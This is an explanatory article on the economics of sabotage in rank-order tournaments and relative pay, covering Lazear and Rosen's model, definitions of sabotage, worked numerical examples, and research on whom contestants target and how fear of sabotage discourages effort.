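# Sabotage in rank-order tournaments and relative performance evaluation

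## Tournaments, relative pay and what counts as sabotage

In a contest, people compete for a prize by spending time, money or work that they cannot get back. A rank-order tournament is a contest in which the prizes depend only on the order in which the contestants finish. A runner who wins by an inch takes the same gold medal as one who wins by a lap. Economists also use the term outside sport, for example for a promotion that goes to the best of several candidates or a bonus for the month's top salesperson.

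A contestant in a tournament can get ahead by performing better, which is usually what the organiser wants, or by making a rival perform worse. Economists call it sabotage when a contestant harms a rival for this purpose. They have studied it since the 1980s, first with mathematical models of pay inside firms and later with laboratory experiments, workplace surveys and professional sports records.

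### Pay by output and pay by rank

Suppose a shop has two assistant managers, Ana and Ben. The owner could pay each of them a piece rate, meaning a fixed sum for every sale, so that Ana's pay depends only on her own sales. The owner could instead pay Ana a bonus for every sale she makes beyond Ben's total. This is relative performance evaluation, which means any scheme that rewards someone partly for doing better than others. Or the owner could announce that whoever sells more this year will become store manager. This is a tournament, in which the prize depends on who sells more and not on the size of the gap.

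In their survey of incentive theory, *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) describe the tournament as an extreme form of relative evaluation because the only information it uses is who came first. The opposite extreme, in their account, is collective evaluation, such as a team bonus, under which Ana gains when Ben does well.

The modern theory of tournaments began with Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), which noted that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president. Nobody's skills triple in a day, so the raise can hardly reflect a sudden increase in what the person is worth. Lazear and Rosen argued that the president's salary is a prize. It may do little to make the president work harder, but it gives everyone lower down a reason to work hard for years in the hope of winning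 it.

They then asked whether prizes of this kind motivate people as well as piece rates do. In their model, two equally able workers each choose an average level of output, μ, at a personal cost C(μ) that rises faster as μ increases. Lazear and Rosen interpreted μ as a lifetime's investment in skill, but it can stand for any kind of effort. Actual output is q = μ + ε, where ε is luck, which averages zero and is independent between the two workers. Each unit of output is worth V to the firm.

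Under a piece rate, firms compete for workers until they pay the full value V per unit, and a worker adds effort until the cost of one more unit, C′(μ), equals V. This amount is efficient because any further unit would cost the worker more than it is worth.

In the tournament the winner receives W₁ and the loser W₂, and the prize spread is W = W₁ − W₂. More effort now pays only through the chance of winning. When the two workers are level, one more unit of μ raises that chance by g(0), the probability density of a tie in luck. It is high when luck matters little, so that a small lead usually decides the result, and low when luck swamps everything. Each worker therefore adds effort until

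W × g(0) = C′(μ).

If the firm sets the spread W at V/g(0), the condition becomes V = C′(μ), as under the piece rate. Competition for workers forces the average prize up to the average value of a worker's output, so expected pay is the same too.

For example, suppose each sale is worth $10 to the shop, and the effort of making her hundredth sale is as bad for Ana as losing $10. A piece rate of $10 leads her to aim for 100 sales and earns her $1,000 on average. Now suppose each person's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 sales. If Ana and Ben put in equal effort, one extra sale raises her chance of beating him by a little over half a percentage point. A spread of about $1,772 between the prizes makes that increase worth $10, and prizes of $1,886 and $114 give this spread while keeping average pay at $1,000. Ana and Ben again aim for 100 sales each, and luck decides who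 wins.

This equivalence holds for risk-neutral workers, who care about their average pay but not how much it varies. Most people also care about variation, such as the difference between $1,886 and $114. Lazear and Rosen found no general rule for which scheme risk-averse workers would prefer. In their calculated examples, workers with more outside income preferred the tournament across a much wider range of luck than workers with less.

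They also noted that a fixed standard motivates workers as well as a rival does. The owner could pay a large bonus to anyone who sells more than a set number, and with the right bonus Ana would work just as hard. Since a quota or a piece rate can produce the same effort without setting workers against each other, an organisation needs some further reason to rank them.

### Why organisations use rank

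One reason is that it is often easier to rank workers than to measure how much each one produced. A sales total is simple to count, and Lazear and Rosen observe that firms typically pay salespeople by the piece. It is hard to tell how much a junior executive added to the year's profits, but a superior may still be able to judge which of two executives did better. O'Keeffe, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (1984), in *Economic Contests*, give the example of an essay prize, where the judges need to read the best few entries carefully but can skim the rest.

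Comparing workers also removes the luck they share. If roadworks close the street outside the shop, Ana and Ben both lose customers. A piece rate or a fixed quota would unfairly penalize both, but the roadworks have little effect on which of them sells more. In Lazear and Rosen's account, a worker's measured output contains a shared random part with variance σ²ₛ and an individual part with variance σ²ᵢ. A piece rate exposes the worker to both, with a total variance of σ²ₛ + σ²ᵢ. In a comparison of two workers, the shared part cancels, leaving the individual luck of both, with variance 2σ²ᵢ. The comparison is therefore less noisy whenever shared luck varies more than individual luck.

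The drawback of this formula is that Ana's result now depends on Ben's luck as well as her own. Gibbons (1996), in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, describes Bengt Holmström's 1982 answer to how much weight Ben's sales should have. The best simple linear contract pays a worker a salary, plus a rate b on the worker's own output, minus a smaller rate d on the average output of comparable workers. The rate d should be close to zero if shared luck hardly varies, because subtracting other people's results would only add noise, and close to b if shared luck varies a great deal. Full reliance on comparison, where d equals b, is therefore the limiting case. A tournament goes further by ignoring the size of the gap between workers' outputs.

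Some rewards cannot be divided. O'Keeffe and colleagues note that a company has one chief executive because several would confuse the lines of responsibility. It can therefore offer its managers only a chance at the post. A fixed prize also protects workers from their employer. A boss who alone judges the work has an incentive to call it bad and keep the bonus. Fleckinger and colleagues explain that if the firm must pay the prize to somebody, the boss saves nothing by marking everyone down.

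Fleckinger and colleagues find that relative pay suits workers whose results rise and fall together for outside reasons, or whose efforts get in each other's way, as when two retailers sell the same product to the same customers. Collective pay does better when one person's effort makes another's more productive.

### The assumption that rivals cannot touch each other

In Lazear and Rosen's equation for output, q = μ + ε, a worker's result depends only on their own effort and luck, so nothing Ana does can change what Ben sells. Lazear and Rosen also assumed that contestants do not collude, and that they decide how much to invest before they know whom they will face. These assumptions are reasonable enough for a young person deciding how much training to get. They fit the vice-presidents less well, because they work in the same building for years, rely on each other's departments for information,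 and know who else wants the top job.

Gibbons and Murphy (1990), in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, list three temptations that relative pay creates once workers can affect each other: to sabotage co-workers' measured performance, to agree with co-workers to take it easy, and to apply for jobs where the co-workers are inept.

*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic literature, names Dye (1984) and Lazear (1989) as the first to allow for this sort of destructive behaviour. Dye's *The Trouble with Tournaments* is a three-page note whose abstract lists other problems with tournaments: the difficulty of handicapping workers of unequal ability, the instability that rival pay schemes cause, collusion, and the difficulty of naming a winner when work has many dimensions. Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* put uncooperative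 behaviour at the centre of the argument and used it to explain why a firm might want to keep pay differences small.

### A definition of sabotage

The word "sabotage" had an older meaning in labour disputes. In 1921 the economist Thorstein Veblen called sabotage the "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency", meaning deliberately working below capacity. Workers who go slow in a wage dispute harm their employer, and no rival need be involved.

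Lazear defined sabotage in 1989 as "any (costly) actions that one worker takes that adversely affect the output of ..." (quoted in Chowdhury and Gürtler). The cost includes the time and effort of doing the damage, the effort of hiding it and the risk of punishment, as well as any money spent.

Lazear's wording needs two additions. First, it should cover measured performance as well as output. If Ben makes 100 sales and Ana, who keeps the tally, writes down 80, Ben's output is unchanged, but he may lose the promotion. Second, it should include the purpose of the action. If Ana wrecks Ben's display while chasing a shoplifter, she lowers his sales at some cost to herself, but nobody would call that sabotage. Sabotage is therefore a costly action that lowers a rival's output or measured performance and is taken to improve the doer's own standing.

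Self-promotion raises a contestant's own measured performance without lowering the rival's. Ana may remind the owner of her real successes, flatter the owner, or add twenty imaginary sales to her own tally. With only two contestants, this can have the same effect on who wins as sabotage, since anything that raises Ana's chance of winning lowers Ben's by the same amount. However, the shop loses nothing that Ben produced.

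Cheating means breaking the rules, and it only partly overlaps with sabotage. An athlete who takes a banned drug cheats but does not sabotage anyone, because the drug affects the athlete's own performance. Sedating someone else's racehorse would be sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler contrast doping with an allegation that Sonny Liston, in a heavyweight title fight of the 1960s, had a banned substance on his gloves that irritated the eyes of his opponent, the future Muhammad Ali. If the allegation is true, Liston was both cheating and sabotaging his opponent.

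Sabotage can also be legal. In the 1890s John Patterson, owner of the National Cash Register Company, employed men to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling the orders they had just placed. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, these men did not have to sell any of Patterson's own machines, so he was paying them only to lower his rivals' output.

Punishment and spite can do the same damage as sabotage and differ from it only in purpose. A person who punishes is responding to a broken norm or an unfair act, often without expecting to profit. People in power can present sabotage as punishment. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite the house arrest of Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party won 59 percent of the vote in the Burmese election of 1990. The ruling junta called her detention punishment, but it kept a winning opponent out of power. Spite is harming someone without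 gaining from it, as when people in an experiment give up some of their own money to destroy a stranger's.

Sabotage is hard to distinguish from spite when only rank is at stake. Chowdhury and Gürtler say that saboteurs act for material benefit. Yet they also count as sabotage an experiment in which people on a fixed wage paid to worsen others' results and so improve their own place in the ranking. A definition based on standing, with or without money attached, fits this behaviour better. Spite would then cover cases where the person doing the harm gains neither money nor rank.

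### Hard cases

Withheld help is worth distinguishing from sabotage by asking what the rival would have achieved otherwise. If Ana discovers a clever way to arrange the window and does not tell Ben, she is withholding help, because he sells what he would have sold had she never worked there. If her job includes passing on messages from Ben's customers and she holds them back, she is sabotaging him, because he sells less than he would have with an ordinary colleague in her place. Chowdhury and Gürtler use the term more broadly. They think of sabotage as the opposite of help, which makes it natural to put less help and more harm on a single scale. Their examples of sabotage include employees at Microsoft who, under the ranking system Steve Ballmer introduced, withheld information so that colleagues would not get ahead of them. Many cases in real offices will fall somewhere between withheld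 help and sabotage, because what colleagues owe each other is seldom written down. The difference matters when reading evidence from firms, since employees who lend each other fewer tools are not necessarily sabotaging each other.

A true report that damages a rival can also count as sabotage. If Ben really has been padding his figures and Ana tells the owner, her report lowers his measured performance. If she made it to win the promotion, it meets every part of the definition. Chowdhury and Gürtler accept this consequence. They suggest that exposing a politician's lies can be a form of sabotage that benefits society, since voters choose better and candidates have less reason to lie. Their examples also include an advertising campaign in which the soup maker Progresso told shoppers that its rival Campbell's sold 95 soups containing the flavour enhancer MSG. Campbell's soup sales in the United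 States fell by 4 to 5 percent. "Sabotage" in this literature therefore describes an act's effect and purpose, not whether the act was wrong. If Ana would have reported Ben even without a promotion at stake, she was not sabotaging him, though an outsider who saw only the report could not tell.

Ordinary defence is hard to classify mostly in sport. It makes more sense to count a goalkeeper's save as effort than as sabotage, because stopping goals is part of what a football team is there to produce. Read literally, though, the definition of sabotage would include a save, which takes effort, lowers the other team's score and is meant to win the match. A foul is different because the rules forbid that way of stopping an opponent. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that Balafoutas and colleagues, in a 2012 study of judo, measured sabotage by the penalties referees give for illegally hindering an opponent's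 attack. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, studying Spanish football, used a broader measure and treated a larger number of defenders in the starting line-up as a sign of sabotage. That makes the term very broad, since a team that fields an extra defender may do nothing except defend well.

Defence against sabotage is a simpler case. If Ben puts a password on his customer list, he spends effort that sells nothing, and the shop would be better off if he didn't need to, but Ana's sales don't change.

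## Why ranking rewards harming a rival

In Lazear and Rosen's equation for output, Ana cannot affect what Ben sells. Once the equation includes a term for harm to a rival's sales, the prize that motivated both of them to work hard also motivates them to harm each other.

### The model with two contestants

Call Ana contestant 1 and Ben contestant 2. Let e be the effort each of them makes, s the sabotage each does to the other, and ε luck, as before. A unit of sabotage lowers the victim's output by one unit, so

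Ana's output = e₁ − s₂ + ε₁

Ben's output = e₂ − s₁ + ε₂.

Ana wins if her output is larger than Ben's, which happens when

(e₁ + s₁) − (e₂ + s₂) > ε₂ − ε₁.

Ana's effort and her sabotage enter this condition only as a sum. Making one more sale shifts the gap between her and Ben by one sale in her favour, and so does spoiling one of his. The prize depends only on who is ahead. The owner has reason to care which she does, because the shop gains a sale from her effort and loses one from her sabotage.

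By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why contestants would help each other. *Help and Factionalism in Politics and Organizations* makes this point about elections and promotions, where rewards are usually fixed and depend only on relative performance.

Now suppose that effort costs e²/2 and sabotage costs k·s²/2. One more unit of effort then costs about e, and one more unit of sabotage about k·s, so both start out cheap and become more expensive the more a person does. The number k measures how expensive harm is compared with effort. When Ana and Ben are level, an extra unit of either raises Ana's chance of winning by g, short for Lazear and Rosen's g(0), so with a prize spread of W it is worth gW to her. She therefore adds effort until e equals gW, and adds sabotage until k·s equals gW. Ben faces the same choice, so the two stay level. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing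 course alone,

e = gW and s = gW/k.

For example, suppose each person's luck is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width 10. The density of the difference between two such draws peaks at zero, where g is 0.1. If W is 10 and k is 2, then gW = 1, so each contestant makes 1 unit of effort, does 0.5 units of sabotage, and produces 0.5 units on average.

If a unit of output is worth 1 to the shop, Lazear and Rosen's rule prescribes a spread of 10. Without sabotage, each person produces 1 at a cost of 0.5, leaving a surplus of 0.5. With sabotage, each person's output falls to 0.5, while effort still costs 0.5 and harming the rival costs another 0.25. The surplus is then −0.25 per person, so the shop and its two workers would together be better off if the workers stayed home. Sabotage lowers the surplus by 0.75 per person, of which 0.5 is lost output and 0.25 is the cost of the sabotage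 itself.

Ana and Ben gain nothing by sabotaging each other, since each still wins half the time, but neither has a reason to stop. Suppose both make 1 unit of effort. If Ben does no harm, half a unit of sabotage raises Ana's chance of winning from 50 to 54.9 percent, which is worth 0.49 to her and costs 0.25. If Ben sabotages her by the same amount, sabotaging him back raises her chance from 45.1 to 50 percent, again a gain of 0.49 for 0.25. Ana therefore does better by sabotaging Ben whatever he does, and the same is true for Ben, although each would be 0.25 better off if both refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

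Doubling the prize W doubles both effort and sabotage, which is why Lazear saw a case for keeping pay differences small. More luck reduces both: if the range of luck were ten times as wide, g would fall to 0.01, and contestants would do a tenth as much of each.

### Four premises and their weak points

The argument's first assumption is that the reward depends on rank. Few people's pay depends on rank alone, so the example may exaggerate the problem. Under the linear contract that Gibbons describes, with Ben as the only comparable worker, Ana earns b for each unit of effort and a smaller rate, d, for each unit of harm. She chooses e = b and s = d/k. If b is 1, d is 0.4 and k is 2, she does 0.2 units of sabotage, less than half as much as in the tournament. The incentive to sabotage therefore falls in proportion to relative pay, and a pure piece rate removes it. But a firm that pays its sales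 staff by the piece may still have to promote one of them, which would again make a reward depend on rank.

The prize may also be less fixed than the model assumes. *Target Setting in Contests with Sabotage* analyses a contest in which two rivals of unequal ability first choose the prize they will receive if they win. A more ambitious target makes productive effort harder. In equilibrium, neither contestant sabotages the other. The arrangement is unusual, since employers rarely let candidates set the salary of the job they are competing for, but it shows that contestants won't necessarily sabotage each other even when they can.

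The argument also depends on Ana being able to reduce Ben's output. If he works in another city and a computer counts his sales, k is so large that s is practically zero, and Lazear and Rosen's original result holds again. Partial protection reduces the damage more than proportionally. If only half of each unit of sabotage takes effect, each unit is worth half as much to Ana, so she does half as much of it, and the damage to Ben falls to a quarter.

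However, Ben has to pay for protection. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 2005 survey in which American firms spent between 8 and 24 percent of their computing budgets on data security. Much of that spending presumably guards against ordinary criminals, so it is a poor measure of the costs rivals impose on each other. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, theorists had not studied defence against sabotage in contests by 2015.

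Next, the first unit of harm must have almost no downside for the contestant who does it. The formula k·s²/2 assumes this, which guarantees that contestants will do some sabotage. But for many people the first act is probably the hardest. Someone who has never hidden a colleague's messages has to overcome their conscience and risk their job for the first time.

To allow for this, let each unit of sabotage carry an extra cost c, so that the total cost is c·s + k·s²/2. Ana then chooses s = (gW − c)/k, and does no harm if c is at least gW. In the example, gW is 1. If each unit of sabotage carried a 5 percent risk of losing a job worth 20 to her, c would also be 1, and Ana would not sabotage Ben. In *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) model harm differently and similarly find that, with equally able contestants, a firm can still reach the efficient outcome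 of Lazear and Rosen's model if sabotage is ineffective or costly enough.

When contestants in an online competition rate each other's entries, they can sabotage a rival in a moment by giving a bad score. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) includes an example with a $5,000 prize, where a cost of sabotage between $0.06 and $0.23 seems plausible. In the equilibrium that covers this range, strong contestants sabotage other strong contestants, but weak ones sabotage nobody. The strong entries in the example beat the weak ones even after sabotage, so weak contestants have little to gain from giving them bad scores, even at such a low cost.

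The last premise is that nothing offsets the gain from harming a rival. This fails if Ana shares in what Ben produces. Beviá and Corchón (2006), in *Rational Sabotage in Cooperative Production with Heterogeneous Agents*, study people who divide what they produce together. Sabotage lowers the total but can raise the saboteur's share. They find that, other things equal, people have more incentive to sabotage under meritocratic rules, which tie shares to contributions, than under egalitarian ones. A companion paper, *Rational sabotage in cooperative production*, adds that the result depends on congestion, meaning how much people's contributions get in each other's way.

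Suppose Ana and Ben each work 50 hours, and their joint sales are ten times the square root of their total hours. Each extra hour adds fewer sales than the last because they are increasingly chasing the same customers. With 100 hours they make 100 sales. If Ana wastes 19 of Ben's hours, 81 useful hours remain and sales fall to 90. Under equal shares, her part drops from 50 to 45, so she loses by sabotaging him. If shares follow useful hours, she receives 50/81 of the 90 sales, or about 55.6, so she gains even though the shop loses ten sales. When half the sales are shared equally and half by useful hours, her loss from lower total sales nearly cancels her gain from a larger share.

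Without congestion, Ana would gain nothing by wasting Ben's hours. If every hour produced one sale and each person's share were proportional to their hours, she would receive 50 whatever happened to Ben, because sharing by contribution would amount to a piece rate. *Equal, proportional, and mixed sharing of cooperative production* analyses rules between equal and proportional shares, and finds that the weight on relative contributions affects productive work as well as sabotage. An organisation that moves toward equal shares to prevent sabotage may therefore also change how hard people work.

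A team bonus can offset the gain from sabotage in a tournament. Suppose the owner keeps the prize but also pays both workers β for every unit they produce between them. Each unit of harm now costs Ana β in lost bonus, so she chooses s = (gW − β)/k, while her effort rises to gW + β. With β at 0.5, sabotage in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If β were larger than gW, s would be negative, and Ana would want to help Ben. *Helping under a Combination of Team and Tournament Incentives* (Danilov, Irlenbusch and Harbring, 2019) studies how a team bonus can encourage help among people who also compete for a prize.

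Even without any sharing, a contestant may want to avoid a close race. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a 2005 model by Matthias Kräkel in which contestants first choose whether to help or harm each other, then see what the other has done and decide how hard to work. People work hardest when the result is in doubt. If Ben starts well ahead, sabotaging him would make the race closer and force Ana to work harder. She may prefer to help him, giving up most of her chance of winning so that she can work less. The owner would see less sabotage but also less work.

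Helping Ben makes sense for Ana only if the effort she saves is worth more than the chance of winning she gives up. In the two-person example, it is worth far less. If Ana helped Ben to a lead of one unit, both would later reduce their effort from 1 to 0.9. Ana would save effort worth about 0.1, but her chance of winning would fall from 50 to 40.5 percent, a loss worth 0.95. Kräkel's result is a reason to doubt that ranking always leads to harm, but it holds only in contests where a small change in the lead has a large effect on how hard people work.

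### The discouragement effect

A person who expects to be sabotaged may see little point in working, and the resulting fall in effort is called the discouragement effect. Chowdhury and Gürtler count it among the harms of sabotage, along with wasted resources and lost output.

In the two-person example, Ana makes 1 unit of effort whether or not she and Ben can sabotage each other, because e = gW does not contain s. Ben's sabotage takes half a unit from Ana's output however much she produces, so her next sale improves her chance of winning as much as it would without the sabotage. Effort falls a little if only one of them can sabotage, because the race is then less close. If only Ben could, both would make about 0.95 units of effort.

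Sabotage discourages effort when it reduces the return on each unit of effort. Suppose sabotage divides output instead of subtracting from it, so that Ana produces e₁/(1 + s₂) plus luck. For instance, if Ben discards a fixed proportion of her customers' orders, he does more damage the more orders she brings in. An extra unit of effort now adds only 1/(1 + s₂) to her output, so she chooses e = gW/(1 + s). With the same prize and costs as before, effort falls from 1 to about 0.80, sabotage settles at about 0.25, and average output is about 0.64. Output is higher than in the first version, but this doesn't show that proportional harm is milder, because a unit of sabotage has a different effect in each version.

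Effort can also fall because sabotage takes up time and energy that would otherwise go into work, an effect economists call crowding out. In the model in *Sabotage in Contests: An Overview* (Amegashie, 2013), effort and sabotage draw on the same limited supply, and their cost depends only on the total, e + s. The equilibrium condition therefore determines the total but not how it is split between them. With the numbers used so far and a cost of (e + s)²/2, the total is 1. If Ana and Ben each devote a third of it to sabotage, effort falls to two-thirds and output to one-third. Each works less because harming the other takes up time, and would do so even without expecting any harm in return. An experimenter who sees effort fall once sabotage becomes possible needs to know whether crowding out or discouragement is responsible, because secret sabotage that nobody expects could crowd out effort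 but could not discourage it.

*Productive versus destructive efforts in contests* (Amegashie, 2012) models a contest with two stages. Contestants first spend resources to make their rival's effort more expensive. They then compete in a Tullock contest, where each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. In this model, when the prize is small, nobody sabotages, and a larger prize brings more effort. Once the prize passes a threshold, effort stops rising and a larger prize brings only more sabotage.

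A version with constant costs shows why. Let c now be the cost of one unit of effort and W the winner's prize, with nothing for the loser. When the two contestants are equal, each makes W/(4c) units of effort. Ana would also gain W/(4c) for each unit she added to Ben's cost. Suppose adding one unit costs her 2.5. She does him no harm as long as W/(4c) is below 2.5. If it is higher, each contestant raises the other's cost until W/(4c) falls to 2.5, so effort stays at 2.5.

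If each contestant's cost per unit of effort, c, starts at 1, a prize of 5 leads each to make 1.25 units of effort and a prize of 10 leads each to make 2.5, with no sabotage in either case. With a prize of 20, they still make 2.5 units each, but each has doubled the other's cost of effort from 1 to 2. Neither is better off than with a prize of 10. With a prize of 10, each expects to win 5 and spends 2.5 on effort, which leaves 2.5. With a prize of 20, each expects to win 10 but spends 5 on effort and 2.5 on sabotage, which also leaves 2.5.

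Making the prize less attractive to a rival has a similar effect, since a contestant's effort depends on how much the prize is worth to them compared with how hard it is to work for it. If Ana convinces Ben that managing the shop is a miserable job, she can discourage him as much as by making his work harder. Amegashie's overview treats lowering the prize's value to a rival and making the rival's work harder as mathematically equivalent.

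The prediction that rank gives people a reason to do harm is therefore more robust than any prediction about effort. A larger prize increases effort in the additive model, but it increases only sabotage above the threshold in Amegashie's raffle contest. *Sabotage in team contests* (2019) finds that discouragement disappears for some team members. People may also hold back when there are three or more contestants, to avoid becoming the main target.

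### When the effort is wasteful

In the shop, effort produces sales, so anything that deters it does damage. But some contests reward effort that produces nothing of value. When several companies lobby for a single government licence, for example, the lobbying may only decide who receives it. Economists call this rent-seeking. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that sabotage may then be beneficial, because people who expect it may put less effort into the contest. They give the example of an employee who seeks promotion by pestering or even bribing the boss. If colleagues start to undermine these attempts, the employee may give up without any loss of useful work.

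This saves resources only if contestants reduce the resources they put into effort by more than they put into harm. Whether they do depends on how the harm works. The table applies the earlier examples to contests in which effort produces nothing of value, so only the amount of resources each contestant uses matters.

| How sabotage works | Spending per person without sabotage | Spending per person with sabotage |
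|---|---|---|
| It subtracts from output | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| It subtracts from output and uses the same time as effort | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It divides output | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| It raises the cost of effort (prize of 20) | 5.00 | 7.50 |

Sabotage saves resources only when it divides a rival's output, because the effort it discourages would have used more resources than the sabotage does. When it subtracts from output, it doesn't discourage effort, so the resources used for sabotage are an additional waste. When it raises the cost of effort, contestants exert half as much effort at twice the cost per unit, so they use as many resources on effort as before, plus those they use on sabotage.

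Spending is a sufficient measure only if the effort does no other harm. If the threat of exposure made politicians lie less, the public might gain even if the candidates spent more in total. Spending also overstates the waste when the effort is useful. Amegashie's overview cites several economists who argue that lobbying can give officials information they need to make a good decision, in which case sabotage deters some useful lobbying.

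Sabotage does the most damage where effort benefits people outside the contest. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite William Baumol's 1992 analysis of firms racing to develop an innovation, in which one firm can sabotage a rival's research. The rival loses profits, and the public may lose an invention worth far more to the public than the prize was to either firm.

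## Which rivals are harmed, and whether larger contests reduce it

If Ana and Ben are the only contestants for a promotion, Ana can sabotage only Ben. Once a third assistant manager, Carla, competes for it, Ana also has to decide whom to harm, a choice economists call targeting. Targeting affects who wins, who chooses to compete, and how hard people work before the owner decides whom to promote.

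### Why contestants attack the favourite

Game theorists know the problem from the three-way duel, or truel. Suppose three people hit their targets 90, 70 and 50 percent of the time, and all fire at once, each at the more dangerous of the other two. Both opponents fire at the best shooter, who survives the first volley only 15 percent of the time. Nobody fires at the worst shooter. Chowdhury and Gürtler trace the idea to Shubik, who showed in 1954 that the best shooter may not be the most likely to survive.

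Promotions can work the same way. Suppose each person's luck again falls anywhere in a range of width 10, Ana and Carla are level, and Ben is on average two sales ahead of them. Spoiling one of Ben's sales raises Ana's chance of winning by about 4.8 percentage points, while spoiling one of Carla's raises it by only about 3.2. Harming one rival helps Ana only if she also finishes ahead of the other, and she is more likely to finish ahead of Carla than Ben.

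Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, proved that for most of the distributions economists use for luck, a saboteur gains more from destroying a unit of a rival's output if that rival is more likely to win. The proof assumes that the damage from different saboteurs adds up, so that a second attack on a rival reduces that rival's output by as much as the first.

Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, also found that abler people suffer more attacks, and that the ablest may not have the best chance of promotion. In Chen's model, each further attack on the same person does less damage than the last, so according to Münster the contestant with the highest expected output is not always the main victim. Who is most at risk in Chen's model depends on how good people are at the job compared with how good they are at sabotage, so a good salesperson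 with no talent for sabotage is in the most danger.

People can also become targets because they are easy to harm. Münster's example is new employees, who depend on colleagues for information about the job. If some contestants are more vulnerable than others, the tournament may reward the ability to withstand sabotage. Münster relates both kinds of victim to psychological research on workplace bullying. Some studies found that victims were more punctual, conscientious and ambitious than other employees, while others found them unassertive and bad at handling conflict. Both findings fit the model, but psychologists often explain the first by group norms, since colleagues may resent someone who works too hard even if no promotion is at stake.

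An experiment with bowerbirds comes closer to isolating the motive. Male bowerbirds build and decorate structures called bowers to attract females, and they often wreck each other's. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 2001 study by Madden in which bowers with an artificially large number of berries suffered more destruction. Because the number of berries was artificial, the owner's quality cannot explain the extra attacks.

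Sports such as judo, where abler competitors also suffer more fouls, provide weaker evidence of targeting because each fighter has only one opponent and cannot choose whom to foul.

### Equal chances for unequal people

Suppose a given total amount of sabotage takes the same effort however a person divides it among their rivals. Ana can then shift some of her sabotage from Carla to Ben with no extra effort, and she gains by doing so as long as Ben is more likely to win than Carla. In Münster's model, if every contestant sabotages every rival, these shifts continue until all contestants have the same chance of winning.

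For example, suppose Ben finds selling easier and so makes 1.3 units of effort, while Ana and Carla make 1 each. With a prize of 10 and k equal to 2, as before, each of the three does 0.25 units of sabotage. Of the total of 0.75 units, 0.45 fall on Ben and 0.15 on each of the others. All three therefore produce 0.85 on average, and each wins a third of the time.

Ben is worse off because he is better at the job. His effort costs him 0.65, compared with 0.5 each for Ana and Carla, and he is no more likely to win. After subtracting the costs of effort and sabotage, he can expect about 2.62 from the contest, compared with about 2.77 for each of them. If all three could get 2.7 elsewhere, Ben would leave and the other two would stay. Münster concludes that a firm may be certain to promote one of its least able candidates, because the more able ones never enter. The firm could keep Ben by raising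 everyone's fixed pay, but it would then pay Ana and Carla more than it needs to.

This doesn't happen in every version of the model. Ben's ability makes each unit of work easier for him, so he does more of it. If work gets harder quickly enough as he does more, he does only a little more than the others, and his advantage leaves him better off. Also, if Ben made more than about 1.4 units of effort, Ana and Carla could not bring him down to their level even by directing all their sabotage at him.

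The gap in ability can still be large. In Münster's example with three contestants, two are able and the third has higher costs of both effort and sabotage. Those costs can be up to two and a half times the others' without lowering the third contestant's chance of winning below a third. Münster adds that people who foresee this have less reason to acquire skills. Lazear and Rosen's original argument for tournaments was that they lead people to make this kind of investment.

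### Why early leaders hold back

A contestant can also become a threat by getting ahead. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2009) models three contestants competing over two rounds. In each round, a contestant can move one step forward at no cost and can also push one rival one step back at a small cost. Everyone sees the positions between rounds. Whoever is in front at the end wins, and a random draw breaks ties.

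All three contestants move forward in the final round because they lose nothing by doing so. The table gives each contestant's chance of winning in the equilibria Gürtler and Münster emphasise, where contestants attack those ahead of them.

| Positions before the final round | Leader or leaders | Others |
|---|---|---|
| One contestant is one step ahead of two others | 0 | 1/2 each |
| Two contestants are one step ahead of a third | 1/4 each | 1/2 |
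| One contestant is two steps ahead of two others | 1/2 | 1/4 each |
| One contestant is at least three steps ahead | 1 | 0 |

A sole leader who is one step ahead is certain to lose because both rivals push the leader back. The leader moves one step forward and two back, while each rival moves one step forward. The rivals cannot undo a lead of three steps.

If the three start tied, none moves in the first round, even though moving takes no effort. Anyone who moved ahead alone would go from a one-in-three chance of winning to no chance. This is an extreme discouragement effect, in which people stop working for fear of doing well.

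The same game has another equilibrium in which everyone works in the first round. Harming a leader helps both of the other contestants, so they have to coordinate on who does it, and a leader who doesn't expect both to attack has less to fear. Gürtler and Münster consider this equilibrium less plausible because the leader is the obvious target. It is hard to settle by theory alone whether people see it that way.

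In a 2013 experiment by Gürtler, Münster and Nieken, summarised by Chowdhury and Gürtler, subjects competed in groups of three over more than one round. Those who led at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage than the others, and subjects worked less in the early rounds because they expected this. They worked harder early on when the experimenters withheld the interim results.

The comparison is good evidence that fear of sabotage was the cause. The difference appeared in the first round, before anyone could have learned that they were far behind and given up. Subjects worked less hard early when results were public, even though a visible lead might have discouraged their rivals.

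In a later model, also from 2013, Gürtler and Münster assume that being sabotaged is painful in itself. Contestants may then help their rivals in the early rounds, or even sabotage themselves, to avoid being targeted later. As in the earlier model, this makes sense only if no contestant can build an insurmountable lead.

### When the target is someone else

Even in Gürtler and Münster's two-round model, the underdog can suffer the most sabotage. Suppose two contestants start one step ahead of the third. If nothing changes before the final round, the third has a one-in-two chance of winning and each leader has a one-in-four chance. If the leaders push the third contestant back another step, only the two of them can still win, and each has a one-in-two chance. In the equilibrium that Gürtler and Münster describe, the leaders therefore direct their first-round sabotage at the underdog, who suffers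 more than twice as much of it as either leader.

The number of prizes also affects which rival is harmed. If the owner promotes nobody but will dismiss whoever sells least, Ana needs to beat only one of the other two, and she is more likely to beat Carla. With Ben two sales ahead and the others level, spoiling one of Carla's sales improves Ana's chance of keeping her job by about 6.8 percentage points, compared with about 3.2 for one of Ben's. With a single winner, spoiling one of Ben's sales helps Ana more.

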